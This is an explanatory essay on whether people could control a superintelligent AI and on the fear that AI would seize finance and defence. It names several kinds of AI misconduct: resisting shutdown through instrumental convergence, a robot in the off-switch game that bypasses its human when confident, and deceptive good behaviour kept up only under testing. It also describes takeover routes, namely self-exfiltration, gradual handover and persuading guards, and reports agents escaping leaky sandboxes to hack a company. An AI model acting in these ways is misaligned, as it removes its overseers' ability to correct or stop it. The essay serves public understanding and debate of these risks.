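# Whether humans could control a superior artificial intelligence, and the fear that it would take over finance and defence

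## What the fear is and where it comes from

One long-standing fear about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a sufficiently capable machine could quickly take control of the systems a civilisation runs on, and that people could not take them back. The usual examples are financial markets and strategic defence, meaning nuclear weapons and their warning and command networks. The argument behind the fear is that people cannot keep control of a mind superior to their own, any more than a weak country can dictate to a strong one, and that it is arrogant to think that having built the mind changes this. Someone can accept this argument and still doubt that AI would take over markets or missiles first, or quickly, while someone who rejects it may still worry a great deal about one poorly guarded weapons system.

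### The main terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters, including planning and persuasion. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A system that planned campaigns better than any general and could also out-argue the best trial lawyer would be a much stronger candidate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise the word. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on the subject. An AI well short of superintelligence could still do serious damage.

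Control means people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop an AI, whatever it would do if left alone. A bank controls its trading program if the staff can halt it whenever they choose. If they can halt it this year, but by next year the bank will have no other way of doing business, they are losing control even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI's aims agree with those of the people it affects. If an AI that manages a hospital's waiting list aims to get the sickest patients seen first, patients and doctors will mostly be content with it. If it aims for a short average wait, it may push slow and difficult cases to the back, and it is then only partly aligned. People often confuse alignment with control, but either can exist without the other. An AI that nobody can stop might happen to share people's aims, and a hostile AI is under control if its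 keepers can unplug the computer it runs on. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over whether people could control it for long if it were not aligned.

A takeover happens when an AI or a group of AIs gains power over human affairs that people can no longer reverse. If an AI ran a stock exchange, along with much else, and could defeat every attempt to replace it, that would be a takeover. A software fault that closes the exchange for a day is not a takeover, because engineers can restart it.

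An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. If someone asks a chatbot why a website is slow, it will list some likely causes. An agent can also read the server's logs, change the code, test the change and put the new version online. Agents are central to the fear because taking control of anything requires action, although a system that only talks might still persuade people to act for it.

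### Sudden seizure and gradual handover

"Takeover" can mean two quite different things. In a sudden seizure, an AI acts against the wishes of the people in charge and takes control before they can respond. It might copy itself out of its developer's computers, break into others and leave governments unable to reverse what it has done. To do this, the AI must have aims that conflict with people's and be able to beat their defences.

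A gradual handover can happen without a battle, and perhaps without hostile aims. For example, a bank lets an AI decide on small loans because it does so better and more cheaply, and later lets it decide on large ones. Ten years later, nobody on the staff knows how to judge a borrower, the regulator audits the bank with its own AI, and a competitor that went back to human judgment would lose its customers. People chose each of these steps freely, and most of the steps were sensible on their own. But at some point, which may be impossible to identify, people can no longer take back the decisions they delegated, and by the definition above a takeover has occurred.

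An off switch helps against a seizure if people reach it in time. It does very little against a gradual handover, because the switch still works but pressing it would do too much damage. The gradual handover is also closer to current disputes within the field. In November 2026, *AI #196*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, described a dispute over "Handoverism", the prospect that whoever builds very powerful AI ends up handing power to it. Critics accuse Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of planning this. Mowshowitz thinks the company has no plan at all, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has answered the accusations at length.

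The stories can also combine. People may hand an important system to an AI for good reasons, and the AI may later use it against them.

### From Butler to Hawking

The first well-known statement of the fear describes people handing power to machines. It appeared in June 1863, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied the ideas of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He observed that machines had developed from levers to steamships far faster than any animal had evolved, and that people were giving them more self-regulating power every day. He expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans, and concluded that people were creating their own successors.

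In his letter, Butler expected people to become the machines' domestic animals without any attack. They would probably be well treated, since the machines would still need them to make repairs and build new machines. He thought the two races' interests were inseparable, at least until machines could reproduce without help. In his account, people were losing power because more and more of them spent their lives tending machines. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he argued that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how serious he was, since in one footnote he identifies a vestigial organ on a tobacco pipe. His test is still a good one, because it depends on whether people could do without the machines, regardless of whether the machines are hostile.

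Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, took up Butler's idea in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel that Butler developed from his letter. Turing gave a reason to expect machines to pull ahead in thought, whereas Butler had mostly considered their usefulness. Turing did not explain how machines would take control.

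In another broadcast the same year, Turing was less sure that machines would take control. He allowed that people might keep them subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought the species would still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Both ideas were in the discussion from very early on, and Turing did not treat the off switch as absurd.

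The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism that makes a fast takeover seem possible. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good argued that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

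Most people who quote the passage leave out the end of Good's sentence. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that it requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because Good expected people to learn the method of control from the machine, but they could rely on its instructions only if it was already honest and willing, and so largely aligned, before they had any hold over it. Good had come nearer to saying this some years earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

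Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In 1998 he revised this view in a biographical note written for an award ceremony. Barrat, who obtained the note from Good's former assistant, reports that Good now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", and that he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. This reason concerns the behaviour of rival states, so one could accept it and still believe that a single careful government might manage the machines well.

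Another of Good's readers, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, had already dropped the condition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he objected that Good had not followed his own idea through, and that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This is nearly the present form of the argument from superiority, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has since made famous. The argument rests on comparing humans to other animals, and opponents will object that those animals did not design humans.

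The version that most people now have in mind dates from 2014, when Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used a Hollywood film to introduce a warning in *The Independent*, titled *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They saw no physical law that would prevent machines from computing better than brains do, and they repeated Good's point about self-improvement. They wrote that one could imagine such technology "outsmarting financial markets" and "developing weapons we cannot even understand", as well as out-inventing researchers and manipulating leaders. The short-term effect of AI would depend on who controlled it, they argued, and the long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades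 and do almost nothing to prepare.

The article is a short appeal for research. It says that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was working on the problem, and the first institute it lists is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Three of its four authors sat on the centre's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned when it publicised the appeal. This doesn't make them wrong, but it helps explain why they listed possibilities without arguing for any in detail. Their wording is also milder than the fear that grew out of it. Outsmarting the market doesn't require controlling it, since a very good hedge fund does so every year, and inventing a new weapon is different from seizing an existing arsenal.

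### Why finance and defence

Butler mentioned neither banks nor armies. They became the standard examples partly because finance and defence already run largely on machines. Programs place a large share of the orders on the major stock exchanges. Some warships carry guns that, once the crew sets them to automatic, detect and fire on incoming missiles without a further order. An AI seeking influence over either field would find the computers already installed.

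Speed is another source of the fear, because human supervision can become a formality when events move too fast. A trading program can respond to a price change in far less than a thousandth of a second, while a person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. Some market crashes have been mostly over within minutes. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves a head of government a few minutes to decide what to do.

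People name finance and defence more often than other fast, automated systems, such as the electricity grid, probably because each gives its holder power over other things. Money can buy computers, labour and political support, and armed force can compel people who cannot be bought. Whoever held either could use it to get more. None of this establishes that an AI could take control of them. Automation offers a means of gaining control, but it has also led exchanges and armed forces to build in ways of stopping their systems.

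Fiction had made the defence example widely known long before 2014. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), and in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer sole charge of its nuclear missiles so that no human panic or malice can start a war. The builders seal the machine off so that nobody can sabotage it, which also means that nobody can switch it off. It discovers a Soviet counterpart, the two machines link up, and they use the missiles to make both governments obey. They take over easily because the people in charge had removed their own means of control as a safety measure.

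### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI agents now do much skilled work alone, but their performance is very uneven. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes it as the time people need for software tasks that an AI completes with 50% probability. METR published its newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It found that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at work calling for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that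 in the company's own research, agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) takes such workplace figures as evidence that the famous charts badly overstate what agents can do in practice. METR found that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, while human researchers stayed in control of the process (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). In several hacking incidents the same year, agents did the hacking. There is no agreement that any existing system is a superintelligence. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, one of its researchers claimed that it surpassed top human intelligence "in some domains" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its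 Head Gets Dumb*), but a superintelligence would have to do so in nearly all domains.

The dispute starts with general arguments about whether humans could control a superior mind. It then moves to what relations between weak and strong states can teach us, and whether a less capable overseer can check a more capable system. The remaining questions are how an AI might gain control of markets or weapons, and how well developers control the AI they have already built.

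## The case that humans cannot control a superior intelligence

The argument against human control has four premises:

1. AI will come to surpass people in planning, persuasion and speed.
2. Its aims will differ at least somewhat from ours, and most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and continued operation.
3. Whoever can out-plan an opponent can foresee the opponent's checks and defeat them.
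4. No less intelligent party has ever lastingly controlled a more intelligent one.

Therefore people will not keep control of a superintelligence.

The first three premises explain how people would lose control, and the fourth, a claim about history, makes that explanation easier to believe. The argument depends heavily on premise 2, because an AI whose aims matched ours exactly would have little reason to defeat our checks, even if it could do so easily.

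Premise 1 is a forecast. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith supports it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by pointing out that a supercomputer can fill a warehouse, whereas a brain must fit in a skull, and that people can copy and edit software far more easily than brains. But Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute, mentioned in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, thinks computing may reach physical limits before it can power a superintelligence. If it does, the rest of the argument has nothing to apply to. People who dispute the other premises usually grant this one for the sake of discussion.

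### Why an AI would resist control

Premise 2 relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that staying in operation and gaining resources help achieve very different aims. An AI that runs a railway and an AI that searches for new antibiotics would both stop doing their jobs if someone switched them off, and both would do better with more computers, even if neither had anything like a survival instinct. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports Hinton's prediction that any smart AI agent will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control.

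Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide* summarises an interview in which Hinton also describes someone telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of the people who emit the gas, while a more intelligent one would understand that the instruction was meant to benefit people. On his account, even an AI that understands us can be dangerous, since he expects a much smarter AI to take control a lot of the time "because that's the way to get stuff done".

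Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of instrumental convergence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that optimal policies tend to acquire and keep power in environments with certain symmetries. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other rule serves the goal better. For example, suppose an AI can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any one of nine others. If the AI is equally likely to have any ranking of the ten outcomes, there is a nine in ten chance that its favourite requires staying on. If staying on leaves *n* outcomes open, the chance is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

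The calculation treats all rankings as equally likely, but developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. It also assumes perfectly optimal agents, and no real system is one. Even if the result applied, it would not show that superintelligent agents will pursue power. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating that claim from the claim that power would be useful for most goals. A hundred million pounds would help almost anyone achieve their goals, yet few people rob banks, because they have other values and might get caught. A superintelligence would presumably be less deterred by the risk of getting caught, so whether it sought power would depend heavily on what else it valued, and its makers have some influence over that.

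Researchers want to build AI that is corrigible, meaning it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down, even though it has reasons to resist. Nobody yet knows whether this is possible in a system capable enough to resist, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

### The charge of arrogance

People who accept the argument often add that confidence in human control is arrogant. They say this partly because the confidence comes from experience with tools, which have always been less able than their makers in the ways that matter for control. A crane is far stronger than its operator, but it cannot plan to resist his control. They also argue that making a mind gives nobody lasting authority over it, just as parents have no lasting authority over their children.

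Stuart Russell collected examples of misplaced confidence in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. One is that calculators did not take over the world, so there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will. He thinks perhaps the most common reply from AI researchers is that we can always switch the machine off. Russell says this won't work. One reason, which follows from premise 3, is that a machine that plans better than its keepers will have considered the switch before they try to use it.

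Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X that humans must never cede control to superintelligence. O’Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, calls this incoherent, partly because it presupposes that people can build a superintelligence and still control it. That assumption is unproven, but Altman's position would be incoherent only if someone had already shown that control is impossible.

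The charge of arrogance proves very little, because it concerns people's motives for holding a belief rather than whether the belief is true. It could equally be made against anyone who confidently predicts what a mind far beyond our own will do. The useful point behind it is that our control of calculators and cranes is almost no evidence that we could control machines that plan, so anyone who is confident of control needs other grounds. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, on a panel with Hinton in August 2026, objected to "doomerism" and described AI as a powerful tool that does harm if people use it badly. That is a fair description of most AI in use, but it doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would still be a tool that people use.

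### Understanding, speed and dependence

A human overseer needs enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). A superior intelligence might deprive people of any of these.

Information about an AI is of little use to overseers who cannot understand it, and they may go on approving decisions that they cannot evaluate. Hinton told a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that machines might come to understand things that our brains cannot, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he also expects AI systems to move towards languages that people cannot read, and doubts that much time remains to intervene while we still understand them. Tests might not help, because an AI that notices it is being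 tested can behave well until the test is over. Hinton calls this the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker that cheated in its emissions tests.

An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person does almost a year's worth of thinking in a week. In an analogy retold in Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400, which is more than two weeks. They can't leave every question until he wakes, so they devise procedures that settle matters without him, and gradually most of his authority passes to them. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, and fast thinking helps less when the work depends on slow physical processes, such as the growth of bacteria in a dish. Still, the analogy shows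 how people could lose control to subordinates who mean them no harm.

A gradual handover removes the remaining requirement, a workable way to stop, because people can no longer do without the system. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* adds that an AI good enough at making decisions could also use manipulation to gain control of decisions that nobody meant to give it. O'Shei thinks individuals already face pressure to delegate, since a programmer who refuses to use AI tools will lose the job to colleagues who accept them.

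AI Impacts also gives the main objection, that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to themselves, even when it makes many decisions for them. A navigation app chooses almost every turn, but the driver still chooses the destination. This is reassuring about software that serves one narrow purpose, but less so about a system that also gives good advice on where to go.

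Anyone who delegates must also choose whom to trust. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, imagines an eight-year-old with no adult ally who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it until he grows up. The job attracts many applicants, and the child can't tell from interviews, work trials or references which of them care about his interests and which only seem to. The child stands for people who train an AI much smarter than themselves by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them. I think the comparison captures the difficulty of judging by results, since honest and dishonest applicants would behave alike until one of them was running the company. But the child is worse off than a developer, who can copy an AI, expose each copy to a different temptation and try to examine its internal workings.

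### How persuasive AI already is

An AI with no physical means of escape might persuade someone to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, has long argued that a confined superintelligence would make its guard want to let it out, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) records. For years there was little evidence on how persuasive AI could be compared with people skilled at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) now reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

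In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a randomly assigned persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The conversation usually lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much more each class of human persuader shifted opinion than the comparison chat did, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

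| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and paid time for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

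The AI lost its lead only when the researchers slowed it down. It normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words. At the debaters' pace of about 50 words every minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion across humans and machines. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

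The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision.

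So premise 1 already holds for one kind of persuasion, between strangers, in writing and at low stakes. The study also counts slightly against the most pessimistic reading of that premise, because the AI's advantage seems to come from volume rather than insight into human weakness, and limiting how fast and how much it could write removed the advantage. Moving someone 13 points on a policy question also falls far short of getting a trained guard to break a rule. But an AI that works beside the same people every day would have thousands of conversations in which to try, and the researchers do not know whether the effect grows with repetition.

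### Yampolskiy and Aguirre on whether control is possible at all

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence" and concludes that it cannot. He criticises researchers in the field for assuming that the problem has a solution, when computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it.

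Part of Yampolskiy's argument is a dilemma about what control would consist of. His example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally may stop in the fast lane of a motorway. At the other extreme is "delegated control", where the system acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for commands. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises his view that literal obedience is unsafe and that people are no longer in control under full delegation. There are options in between, such as a car that pulls over at the first safe place, and good human assistants follow instructions in this way all the time. The dilemma is worrying only if those options become unavailable as the AI grows more capable.

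Yampolskiy considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He regards boxes and off switches as temporary measures at best. He thinks people can achieve "Safer AI" at most, and that there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake. He also offers proofs of impossibility, which bear on whether an overseer can check a more capable system. In an essay for *Nautilus*, he and a co-author compare a human who hopes to control a superintelligence to an ant that hopes to control the result of the American football game going on around it.

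The argument's weak point is that it demands certainty. No one can guarantee that an airliner won't crash either, but we can't infer from that whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten million. Yampolskiy's conclusion that we can't be completely safe is therefore much easier to accept than premise 3, which implies that control would fail. To his credit, he quotes at length a warning from Yudkowsky, who is no optimist, that anyone who declares safe AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design of mind, which a single counterexample would refute.

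Aguirre relies less on proof. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system, and asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. His later paper, *Control Inversion* (2025), says that control would require people to be able to comprehend the AI, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He considers this essentially unattainable, because people would be trying to control a faster and better strategist. Even a well-meaning superintelligence, he argues, would think so much faster and more deeply than its supervisors that their control would be meaningless, like that of the sleeping executive.

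Unpredictability alone does not rule out control. Nobody can predict everything a guard dog or a large company will do, yet owners control both fairly well by limiting what the dog or company can reach. Aguirre could reply that this works only if the owner knows every way around those limits.

### Not building it, and building a mother

Aguirre concludes that people should not build superintelligence, at least for now. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and to impose strict liability on developers who combine the three dangerous properties. Developers could still make what he calls Tool AI, which may be very capable but doesn't combine all three. He leaves open going further once humanity has the scientific understanding to do so safely and has collectively decided to.

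Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reach the same practical conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is about present methods and understanding, which fits Yudkowsky's refusal to call the problem unsolvable in principle. They see the problem as urgent because they believe there will be no second attempt. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, people who share this view hold that once someone activates a superintelligence without having solved alignment, nobody will ever be able to regain control of it or change its goals.

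Hinton has also called for a ban, but he considers more powerful AI inevitable because it is so useful. He therefore looks for a way to live with an AI that people do not control. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* that Hinton expects the idea of humans controlling the technology to become irrelevant once AI is superintelligent. He proposes giving AI something like a maternal instinct. A mother is far more capable than her baby, but the baby's crying determines much of what she does, and Hinton calls this the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

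An AI that could rewrite its own code might delete its maternal instinct. According to ABC Color, Hinton argues that it wouldn't want to. A mother woken at night may wish for sleep, but she wouldn't choose to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is a good answer in part, since an agent that really cares about something has a reason to go on caring, but it assumes that someone has already made the AI care about the right things. Hinton has little to offer on how to do that. BetaKit reports that he described the proposal to a Toronto audience as "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that researchers have no reliable method of ensuring that a superintelligence would put human safety first.

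The mother-and-baby model is also weaker than it sounds. Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that many mothers feel no immediate connection with a newborn and that the bond often develops over time, so there may be no ready-made instinct to copy. A more basic problem is that a baby can get its mother's attention but does not really control her. She decides whether it needs feeding or a vaccination, and constantly overrules it. Hinton is proposing alignment without control, and he would probably not mind that description. Human babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas under his proposal humanity would stay dependent.

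### How well premises 3 and 4 hold up

Premise 3 is more obvious in chess, where both sides start with the same pieces and the better planner wins, than in situations where one side starts with a large advantage. Many prisoners are cleverer than their guards, but most of them stay inside because escape takes tools and information as well as ingenuity. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, answers this by comparing a superintelligence under human confinement to someone "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind five-year-olds", as quoted in Slashdot's *Can We Stop AI Outsmarting Humanity?* The prisoner would see ways out that had never occurred to the builders. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly suggests that a true superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into compliance. I don't see how to settle this in general, but the premise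 becomes more plausible as the gap in ability widens and as people give the AI more tools and information.

Someone could also accept that control would fail but doubt that disaster would follow. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful parties often cooperate or keep out of each other's way, so even a misaligned AI would be unlikely to subjugate people. This argument is about parties that each have real power, though, and if premises 1 and 3 are true, people might not have that power for long.

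Premise 4 rests on few cases, and most of them involve one species displacing another. Campanella (2024) describes the "gorilla problem", in which the ancestors of gorillas, by pure chance, also gave rise to the human line around ten million years ago, and humans went on to marginalise gorillas. *Precedents for the unprecedented* draws the general lesson that a smarter and better organised newcomer usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and that the earlier inhabitants cannot undo the result.

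People often take orders from less intelligent people. Physicists answer to company boards, and ministers dismiss generals. Those who accept premise 4 can fairly say that these gaps are too small to count, and they may say the same about weak states that have held out against strong ones. But if they exclude every case with a small gap, they are left with little besides humans and other animals, and even there *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* doubts that intelligence is the best explanation of human dominance. The paper also identifies what seems to me the most important difference from the AI case, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can shape much of the process of building an AI and decide what powers to give it.

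## The case that people can keep control of what they build

People who think humans can keep control of AI base their case on our power to shape an AI and decide what to connect it to. They deny that its aims must conflict with ours, or that better planning would let it defeat every check. They agree on little else. Some want a new kind of machine, while others think good management is enough.

### Who sets an AI's aims

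The most prominent of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs a company called AMI Labs. The Decoder reports that he expects AI to become more intelligent than people in every domain they can handle, but still expects humans to remain the "apex species". According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he told students in Paris that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are the wrong route to human-like intelligence. His argument about aims should hold whichever route leads to superior AI.

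LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that AI systems, however smart, "will be subservient to us. We set their goals". He thinks people expect a clever machine to want power because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave humans that drive, he argues, because we are a social species with a hierarchy. Orangutans are intelligent, but they live largely alone and have no use for such a drive, and plenty of brilliant people have no wish to be anyone's boss. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that AI also lacks a survival instinct, since it never had to evolve. Developers could add a drive to dominate, but LeCun thinks doing so would be stupid and nobody would buy the result.

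This argument works well against the film scenario of a computer that becomes conscious and resents its masters, but much less well against instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on any instinct.

LeCun's fallback argument is that if someone builds a bad AI, by mistake or on purpose, smarter, good AIs will take it down, much as police deal with criminals. TIME's interviewer objected that the police have a monopoly on force, which good AIs would not have if anyone could download a powerful model. The argument also depends on people already having some powerful AI reliably on their side, so it can't be a reason to think they will. Still, a single failure might not be fatal in a world with many systems of similar ability.

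The best reply to LeCun is that developers don't set a modern AI's aims the way they set a thermostat. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes the method as repeatedly modifying a random system towards the behaviour developers want, without understanding the resulting mechanisms. This training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company trains an AI to shortlist job applicants and rewards it whenever managers approve of the list. The AI may come to look for good workers, or for people these managers will like. Nobody could tell which until a good worker applied whom the managers would dislike.

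One of LeCun's own examples makes the difficulty plainer. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an interview reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames the leaky sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, in which OpenAI ran them. If he is right, the agents broke into another company while pursuing a goal that people had given them. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the break-in, but that is an argument for containment and doesn't support the claim that whoever sets the goal has control.

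LeCun's side can still answer that indirect training may be accurate enough. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, points out that programs trained on photographs produce convincing human faces and almost never leave out a feature such as the nose. If an AI learned human values that well, the remaining errors might be no larger than the differences between one decent person's values and another's. Grace also identifies the main exception, a system that pretends to have the aims its trainers want until it is free to pursue its own. So LeCun's argument holds only if developers can tell when a system is pretending, or have some reason to think that training won't produce one that does.

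### A machine with a reason to accept the off switch

Stuart Russell, who thinks an off switch would fail against an ordinary superintelligence, wants to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and that are uncertain what those preferences are. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) quotes his claim that such a machine "will defer to human control actions".

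Russell and three colleagues worked out the reasoning as a simple game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, begin with Russell's short version of the argument from instrumental convergence, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In their game a robot has an action in mind and three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
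- It can propose the action and wait, so that the person either allows it or presses the off switch.

The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

Suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and presses the off switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the off switch working, because the person will press it only when that serves the robot's own objective.

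Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. When *e* exceeds 0.4, this is less than 2, and the robot does better to bypass her.

The threshold is 0.4 because that is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. In this example, a robot that believes the action is probably good gains from waiting only if the person errs less often than the robot would by acting. The threshold therefore falls as the robot becomes more confident.

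| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses by it if the person ever makes a mistake.

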